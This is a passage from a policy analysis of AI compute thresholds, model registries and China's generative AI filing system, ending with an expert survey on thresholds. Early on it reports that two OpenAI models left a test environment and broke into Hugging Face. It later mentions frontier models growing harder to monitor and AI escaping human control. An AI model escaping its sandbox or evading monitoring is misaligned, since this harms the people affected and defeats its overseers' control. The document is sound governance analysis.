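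In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. If that is right, the duty to report serious incidents failed in the kind of case it was meant for. The EU's enforcement powers were still a few weeks from taking effect, so OpenAI faced no immediate fine for any failure to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the law may not cover future ones.

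The Commission's tone then sharpened. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

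These are sensible questions, but asking how many incidents there had been suggests that officials did not already have complete incident reports. Fifteen months after the duties began, the Commission knew whom to ask and could compel an answer, but it still depended on the companies to tell it what had happened. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament make the same complaint about the whole system. They say the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including figures for compute.

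That would require staff, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. He cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. If all 160 worked on evaluations as labour-intensive as the biology trial, which took four people more than a year, the Office could complete fewer than 40 a year. In practice, many would have to handle documents and legal cases instead. The Office can appoint outside experts, but Christoph considers qualified evaluators even scarcer.

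### Why Europe still uses 10^25

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. Its FAQ says it must do so when technology makes this necessary. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025 and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

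The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. An undated MLex report, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, says the Commission planned to brief national governments in September. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

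Caution about raising the threshold is reasonable because developers plan training runs months ahead, and a threshold that moves often is harder to plan around. By Epoch AI's estimates, an increase to 10^26 would also have excluded all but two of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list. The Commission would then have to rely more on its power to designate individual models. Yet according to LexisNexis, the criteria for systemic risk were among the items to set aside on the same internal list where the threshold review was a priority. Raising the threshold without working on those criteria would cover fewer harmless models but leave officials poorly prepared to identify dangerous models below it.

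### The revoked American order

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the work, report how they protected the training process and the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of their safety tests. The order didn't require particular tests or give the government power to stop a release.

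The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for models. Cluster reporting gave officials a second way to learn of large training runs, which European law does not provide.

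Hardly any finished model crossed the 10^26 threshold while the order was in force. The only two models on Epoch AI's list estimated to exceed it, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were released after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. But the reporting duty also covered plans to train a model, so xAI would have had to report Grok-3 while preparing to train it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it never finalized. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds for models and clusters.

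The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the government, including on their safety tests. The government didn't publish the reports. The order was in force for less than 15 months. It shows that a government can introduce a threshold quickly and aim it at a handful of companies, but also that a threshold is easily removed if its only basis is an executive order.

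### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and assess it before release. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required yearly outside audits. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. A new state board would have updated the compute thresholds from 2027.

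Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to compute thresholds in general. A year later, after the state's working group had reported, he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but reduces the duties attached to it.

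SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its compute threshold covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes, so a model can cross it after pre-training. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

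The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A rule triggered by release would miss the risks from internal use. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

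The revenue test protects start-ups better than SB 1047's cost test did, because a young company can spend $100 million of investors' money long before it earns $500 million. But a well-funded company with a very capable model and few customers would have to publish release reports but no safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million, even though the risk from its model doesn't depend on sales.

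Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incident reports, without naming companies, and the state's technology department will review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, so California's threshold may be harder to update than Europe's.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 FLOP with compute costs of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million, which addressed the gap that the European counting rules leave. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law,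 with the same compute threshold and a revenue test of $500 million.

New York's law still differs in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. This makes it the closest American law to a registry, although the statement covers the company more than its models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its effects cannot yet be assessed. It shows that two large states can agree on a threshold, which partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about differences between states.

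### Access before release, and the bills in Congress

An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the US federal government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. That is long enough for automated hacking tests but too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in biology.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

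That description seems fair. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will hardly treat a request for early access as optional. The arrangement also lets officials examine the model itself before the public can use it, which notification does not. But a company can't look up in advance what will satisfy the government, as it can with a published threshold and a list of duties. By early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests found anything or whether officials treat companies equally.

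Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would write federal powers over AI into statute. None had become law as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ in what developers of advanced models would face. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which amounts to full licensing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let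 the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These consequences are much heavier than having to report to the Commerce Department, so for the reasons given earlier they need a more accurate trigger than compute alone. Evaluators working inside a company could help provide one, because they would see internal test results while a model is still in development and could check compute records that no outside authority can now verify.

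### South Korea's combined test

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Act's safety duties apply to a system that meets this threshold only if it also uses the most advanced AI technology of its time and poses risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

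When South Korea's law took effect, the ministry said that no model in the country or abroad met the conditions, although the compute threshold looks as strict as California's. Epoch AI had by then estimated Grok 4's training compute at 5 x 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold. Either the additional conditions excluded Grok 4 or the ministry didn't consider such estimates reliable enough to act on.

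The third condition also undermines the threshold's purpose as a first filter. Officials have to judge whether a system's risks are wide and serious before the developer is obliged to assess them. They would need test results to make that judgement, but the developer isn't yet required to produce any. South Korea's conditions make more sense for a government that wants to encourage its own AI industry and keep the rule available for later use.

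South Korea's enforcement is also light. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Foreign companies above a certain revenue or number of users must appoint a representative in the country for officials to contact. The government can change the decree without a new act of parliament, so it could tighten the conditions faster than California could change its law.

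### The laws side by side

| Law | Threshold | Other tests | Main duties | Registration | Evaluation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest; Commission can designate smaller models | Reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | Notification; public list required | Developer must test; AI Office may test | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
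| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Must generate language, images or video and be general | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | None | No systemic-risk evaluation required | Same |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | None | Report plans, security and test results | Reports on models and clusters | Developer shares its own results | Revoked January 2025 |
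| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown, audits | Compliance statements to the state | Required before release | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish framework and release reports, report incidents | None | Large developers disclose their assessments | In force since January 2026 |
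| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Disclosure statement by large developers | Large developers disclose their assessments | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US order of June 2026 | Leading models | None published | Early access, formally voluntary | None | Government may test before release | In use, few details public |
| Bills in Congress | Advanced models | Vary | From evaluation to approval before release | Varies | Government evaluations | Not law |
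| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology and serious, wide risk | Manage risks, monitor accidents | Results submitted to the ministry | Developer assesses risks | In force since January 2026, fines suspended |

European authorities have had enforcement powers for four months, and California's law has been in force for eleven. That is long enough to see how a government handles the administrative side, and Europe already provides two examples. The Commission has not updated the EU's threshold, although it had the legal power, a specific recommendation and more than a year to do so. In the Hugging Face incident, a notification system did not deliver the news that officials most needed.

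It is far too soon to tell whether any of these laws makes a catastrophe less likely. If the chance of one were 1% a year and a law halved it, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, so even several decades without one would be weak evidence that the law worked. Companies' behaviour is easier to observe, but the largest developers were already publishing safety policies and testing their models before these duties applied, so their current practices don't show what the laws have added.

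A better test would compare models just above and just below a threshold. If developers test a model trained with 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP much more thoroughly than one trained with 8 x 10^24, the law is probably the reason, since the two models are otherwise similar. The AI Office could begin this comparison now, because developers of general-purpose models have to record their training compute and testing in the technical documentation, which the Office can request even for models far below 10^25 FLOP. The comparison would leave out the open-source models that are exempt from keeping these records, and a developer that deliberately stayed just under the threshold would distort it. But the Commission could learn from it, within a year or two, whether crossing 10^25 FLOP changes what companies do.

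## Model registries: proposals, lessons from other industries, and China's filing system

A registry with a low entry threshold would make that comparison much easier, because officials would already have compute figures and test results for models on both sides of 10^25 FLOP. Neither Europe nor the United States has such a registry, though the European Union receives notices about the largest models and New York will soon collect disclosure statements from their developers. Proposals for a more complete registry date from 2023. China runs a filing system with more than a thousand entries, but built it for a different purpose.

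### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments register models somewhat larger and more capable than GPT-4. They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. A developer that filed a deceptive entry would at least lose its registration, and nobody could legally deploy or use an unregistered model. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had since 2018 been a policy adviser to OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to register.

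The threshold was meant to mark where governments' knowledge ended. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls the aim "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's word for what a state must know about people and property before it can govern them. On this reasoning, a registry is justified if officials don't know what lies above the threshold, as was plainly the case in 2023. Justifying it doesn't require evidence that harm begins at a particular amount of compute, which critics of compute thresholds say is missing.

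McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design in 2024. By their example figures, a model belongs on the registry if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens;
- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters;
- its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field or has been shown to make harm in such a field easier. The fields include biology, chemistry, nuclear technology, hacking and self-replication.

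The second condition would cover some models that the first does not. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, would take only 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP to train on 10^14 tokens but would still have to register. DeepSeek-V3 itself meets none of the first three conditions, so it would have to register only under the fourth, for instance if somebody had shown that it made hacking easier. The fourth condition is the most closely tied to actual danger, but a developer that runs no tests may never find out that its model meets it.

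The table shows how much McKernon and colleagues would ask for in the more sensitive parts of an entry, and what they would leave out.

| Part of the entry | What the developer reports | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, departures from standard designs | Anything detailed enough to copy the model |
| Size | Total parameters, within 10%, and average active parameters | |
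| Compute | All training, including post-training, within 10% | |
| Data | Number of tokens, within 5%, and kinds of data, such as text or genetic sequences | Sources and copyright status |
| Hardware | Combined speed of the clusters, and any cloud provider | Locations |
| Evaluations | Methods and results, including successful attempts to defeat safeguards | Any duty to run a particular test |

The 10% margin for compute looks too strict, since the two standard ways of estimating compute differ by far more than that on average. The evaluation section is more lenient, since a developer that has tested nothing can leave it nearly blank and still register, although officials would at least know from the blank where to look first.

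Because the deadline is public release, developers don't have to file for the many experimental models they never release. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do harm before release, for example if somebody steals it or it escapes control during testing. They also note that American drug developers must file before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers before manufacturing begins. The case for an earlier deadline has grown stronger since 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment, and a registry that requires filing only at release might have had no entry for the models involved.

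### Updates, buyers and the off-switch

Models change so often that a registry needs a rule for when a new version requires a new entry. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's most capable member by 20% in parameters, compute or data, or by a similar margin in a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. DeepSeek's R1, which took about a quarter more compute than V3, would have only just passed the threshold for a full entry. If each new version becomes the next one's baseline, a developer could double compute over four releases, raising it 19% each time, without filing a full entry. The twice-yearly updates would correct the figures, though perhaps months after the release.

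The proposal relies mainly on business customers to enforce registration by requiring them to check that a model is registered. Banks have a similar duty to verify their clients' identities, and American employers must check that new staff may legally work. Customers could look up a model on a public website, which would confirm its registration and keep everything else confidential. Businesses that skipped the check would risk fines in proportion to their size. McKernon and colleagues don't want to prosecute members of the public for using an unregistered chatbot, because that would waste the authorities' time.

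This is a clever way to enforce the rule with few inspectors, and it also reaches foreign developers, because they can't sell to businesses without registering. But a customer who finds a model's name on the website can't tell whether the version now running is the one the developer described. Hadfield suggests that software could check a model's registration continually, perhaps every time a program sends the model a request. That would show whether the registration was still valid, but somebody would still have to check that the running version matched its entry.

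Continual checks would also give the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the registration of similar models, and businesses would have to stop using them.

Hadfield also wants a separate register for AI agents. A model registry identifies the company that built a model, but not the person who told an agent to sign a contract or set up a shop. Companies register an address where anyone can serve them with legal papers. Agents would similarly need a link to someone a court can hold responsible, and a government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law.

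### What drug and pathogen registers made possible

McKernon and colleagues base much of their case for model registries on other industries, where registries are routine. Two of their examples show how far the comparison applies to AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps registers of drugs, medical devices and their makers. Each device has a unique identifier that specifies its model and version. Manufacturers, health workers and consumers report injuries to a separate database, and officials can use the device register and these reports together to link injuries in different hospitals to one product. The drug register also records what each drug is for, which lets officials act against companies that promote it for other uses. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, about 4.6% of its yearly turnover, for doing this.

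Identifiers and incident reports would transfer well to AI, where an official might want to know whether several strange incidents involved the same model. Intended use transfers badly because a general-purpose model has no approved use to exceed. The family rule is also harder to apply than the drug rule it imitates. The FDA lets a company register several strengths of a drug together because they share an active ingredient. A pill also doesn't change after it leaves the factory, while a developer can alter a hosted model overnight. OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 people were using the name for at least fifty models.

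The bigger difference is that a company has to show in clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the FDA's register lists products that have passed a demanding test. McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave such a test out of their proposed registry because they consider the science of AI evaluation too immature. They are probably right about the science, but without a test their registry would do much less for safety than the FDA's.

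The other example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a database of American organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each organisation names a responsible person, lists the agents it holds and everyone with access to them, and describes its security. Officials inspect laboratories to check these statements, and they run background checks on key staff, without waiting for something to go wrong.

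Pathogens resemble AI models more than drugs do, because a laboratory with one vial of a pathogen can grow more. But growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, and the vial has to be transported, whereas a model's parameters are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. The lesson from pathogens is most useful for models that stay on their developer's servers, where inspectors could check who has access to the parameters and how well the company guards them. After a developer publishes the parameters, nobody can list everyone who has them. People also use the copies to build new models with abilities not covered by the original registry entry.

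### Objections and replies

Trade secrets are the developers' most obvious worry, since a registry entry covers information they hide from one another. McKernon and colleagues reply that officials need only enough detail for an expert to tell one design from another, not full instructions for building the model. Hadfield compares the registry to a tax office, which sees confidential accounts without publishing them. These replies answer most of the objection, but developers still have good reason to stay vague about architecture, and an official without expertise can't easily tell whether a guarded answer contains enough detail. This is partly why McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself and train its own specialists. They point to the trouble that followed when American aviation officials let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft.

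Hackers could also steal the registry's confidential records, as they did in 2015 when they obtained 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Neither proposal would put model parameters or training data in the registry, and the later one would also leave out data-centre addresses. But McKernon and colleagues do want the registry to collect the results of attacks on each model's safeguards, including the attacks that worked. A collection of these results for every frontier model would be very useful to criminals. It would be safer for the registry to record only that an attack worked and how serious it was, and for inspectors to read the details at the company.

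Open-weight models are harder to regulate through a registry. If a developer registers a model the day before publishing its parameters, officials learn about it too late to act. Suspending the registration later would stop law-abiding businesses from using the model, but not anyone who already has the file and wants to do harm. Safeguards inside the model don't help much, because users can train them away, as researchers showed with a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for internal use should have to check the register. She considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models, but in the British hacking tests described earlier, the best ones were only months behind closed models. A registry could require developers to file several weeks before they publish parameters, which would give officials time to test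 the model but would also impose a waiting period, which the proposals otherwise avoid.

The burden of registration is a weaker objection for the largest companies. They already know how many parameters and tokens they used, and Hadfield argues that a well-run developer should have this information on file anyway. McKernon and colleagues chose two updates a year because they thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would put companies under constant pressure without revealing much more. The burden grows if many countries require slightly different forms. Countries could accept each other's registrations, as the proposal suggests, but they would have to trust each other with the secrets in them.

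Sceptics also fear that registration will turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry isn't a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, compulsory audits and pauses in development among the policies it could support. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly likewise call registration a foundation for licensing where a need for it becomes clear. That order is reasonable, because a government should know what exists before deciding what to permit. But the sceptics are right to worry about the power to suspend a registration. If suspension makes a model unusable, the agency already has the most important power of a licensing authority, so far without the rules that normally limit one. A law that grants this power should define the danger that justifies using it, set a time limit and let the developer appeal.

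Dangerous developers may also simply not register. Hadfield and colleagues accept that nearly all who comply will mean no harm. They argue that this compliance is still useful, because a large developer missing from the register would stand out and attract police attention. That works if officials have another way to notice the developer, such as through its chip purchases or customers. It doesn't help with a small group that modifies a downloaded model in private.

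### How China's filing system works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two overlapping registers. A company's duties depend on what its service does and whom it reaches, and there is no compute threshold.

China's older filing system covers algorithms. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app. Providers must file within ten days of release, according to the research group Convergence Analysis. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) describes the filing, which gives the algorithm's type, application, core logic and training data sources, along with the company's assessment of its own service. Later rules extended the duty to synthetic images, video and voices,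 and then to language models.

The second register covers generative AI services under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before releasing it. The legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes "dual filing", in which a chatbot's provider files the algorithm with the central regulator and the generative service through the regulator's provincial office.

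The company tests the service before it files. The main benchmark is a national standard, which the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out and which took effect in November 2025. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto test for registering a large model. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, lists the main pass marks:

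| What the tester checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by automatic scan | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |

Testers also check 4,000 pieces of training data by hand. The test questions must cover 31 categories of risk, and the company must keep a list of forbidden keywords and update it weekly.

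A company that only builds an application on a model already on file has a lighter duty and registers with the local office. In both cases, the service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the process. As with the public look-up that McKernon and colleagues propose, a customer can see that a model is on file without seeing its test results.

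The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means filing for the record, but in practice the procedure works much like licensing because a service can't open to the public until it has passed the assessment. Hadfield describes an earlier draft of the test standard as governing the licensing of AI models. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed filings for 216 large models by then, while the national total was 796 services, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) reports. Two months is a long wait for a developer whose lead over competitors may last only half a year.

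### More than a thousand services

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, and local offices had registered 955 applications that use a filed model. These are the latest official counts, published on 20 November in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
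|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) describes the regulator's report that gives the first two national totals. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025, and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the figures for June. The national register grew by about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications while 133 services completed the national filing, so more companies are now building on existing models than filing their own.

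The register has also expanded to new kinds of product. Seven services that run on mobile phones completed the filing in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and three more did so in September and October. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence, its AI service, to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple's case shows that a large foreign company will accept the procedure for access to the Chinese market, but a country with far fewer customers couldn't assume the same.

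Growth in the register doesn't mean that everybody complies. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content in the first stage of a campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits and Tree. That is several times as many products as there are services and applications on the official lists. Some of these products may have been filed, since a filed service can break content rules too. But the number suggests that even a powerful regulator has to police a large market outside its register.

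Updates seem to be another weak point. The CAC's notice for September and October lists a change to only one service's filing, when more than 1,100 services were already on the register. Developers revise language models far more often than this, so most revisions evidently don't lead to a published change. McKernon and colleagues tried to solve this problem with their 20% rule, and China's experience suggests that registries need to address it deliberately.

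### Content control and frontier risk

China's rules were written mainly to control content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the interim measures require output consistent with "core socialist values". Convergence Analysis sees the register chiefly as a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. That explains why the duty to file depends on influence over public opinion. A censor cares about a mediocre chatbot with millions of users, but not about a highly capable hacking model that stays inside a company's laboratory.

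The pass marks fit the same purpose. A model may answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. At that 5% rate, if each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 14 different forbidden requests has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A censor can probably tolerate that, because one forbidden answer to one user rarely changes public opinion. The same standard would be poor for instructions on growing a pathogen, where a single good answer could matter.

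Refusal tests also don't measure a model's ability, which frontier risk partly depends on. Even if some of the 300 questions concern weapons, a model that refuses them all may still be able to answer them, and users of a downloadable model can train the refusals away. The hacking and laboratory trials described earlier measure what people or models can do with the safeguards off, but the Chinese pass marks include no comparable test.

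*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* found only two entries for DeepSeek, the first published in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous. By the end of March 2025, its service was one of 346 that had completed the generative AI filing, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Although the authorities had DeepSeek on record early, nothing in the published entries indicated that this company, out of hundreds, was about to come close to the frontier. Officials may have learned more from the confidential part of the filing.

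Newer Chinese frameworks address frontier risks, mostly as guidance. The national committee that drew up the generative AI standard also published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version discusses AI that helps people acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. It recommends precautions against both but doesn't set a capability test that a model must pass before release.

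The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more specific framework in July 2025. It sets red lines for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception by the model, with "yellow lines" below them as early warnings. The laboratory tested a number of leading models and found none that had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework is much closer to a risk evaluation than the filing tests are, but it is voluntary, and companies can file without applying it.

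A general AI law could make such tests compulsory. One has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed by October 2026. In July the country's main planning agency spoke of speeding it up, according to Merits and Tree. Meanwhile, new binding rules have continued the older approach of extending the register by type of service, and capability still plays little part in who must file. Measures on AI companions and other services that imitate people also took effect in July, and the first such service appeared in the CAC's notice for September and October.

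### What China's experience shows about a frontier registry

China has shown that a government can register AI services in large numbers. By the estimate given earlier, developers worldwide have trained nearly 70 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and China's national register takes in about that many services in a month. The number of entries in a frontier registry therefore wouldn't overwhelm any reasonably staffed agency. The industry has also kept growing under China's system, which makes it hard to argue that registration as such stops innovation. But the two-month average suggests that it slows some releases.

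Chinese offices can process so many filings partly because the tests are standard lists of questions with fixed pass marks. But an official reading a frontier developer's entry would have to judge, without a fixed pass mark, whether the company looked hard enough for dangerous abilities. Seventy such entries could easily take more expert time than a thousand content checks.

The Chinese figures also can't show whether a registry catches dangerous models, because the filing process doesn't screen for them. A developer that trains the country's most capable model but uses it only for its own research doesn't have to file anything under the interim measures. If it later opens the model to the public, the required tests mostly measure how the model handles forbidden topics. So even if the register has never flagged a model for its ability to hack or to help with a biological weapon, such models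 could still be on it.

China could change this more easily than most countries, because it already has the offices and forms, and its developers are used to filing. It would have to extend the filing requirement to models that developers use internally, and require proper capability tests for the few models that might be dangerous. The Shanghai framework already describes many of the tests it could use.

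## What surveys of experts found

Expert agreement matters because a practice that most specialists rejected could hardly count as best practice, although an opinion survey can't show whether a compute threshold or a registry works. In autumn 2024, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the University of Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran what they describe as the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

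The survey team invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part, split fairly evenly among universities, governments, companies and civil society. Each rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 for neutral and a separate option for "I don't know". An average of 1 corresponds to "somewhat agree".

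An average near 0 is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that most people were neutral or that supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. The standard deviation helps distinguish these cases. It is 0 if everybody gives the same answer, and 2 if half the group strongly agrees and the other half strongly disagrees.

### Support for compute as a filter

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
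| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should be based on capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should be based on estimates of risk | 1.07 |
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
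| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts agreed most clearly on what compute should not be used for. They mildly favoured using it to select systems for closer examination, which is roughly Heim and Koessler's position. They were close to neutral on whether there should be compute thresholds at all.

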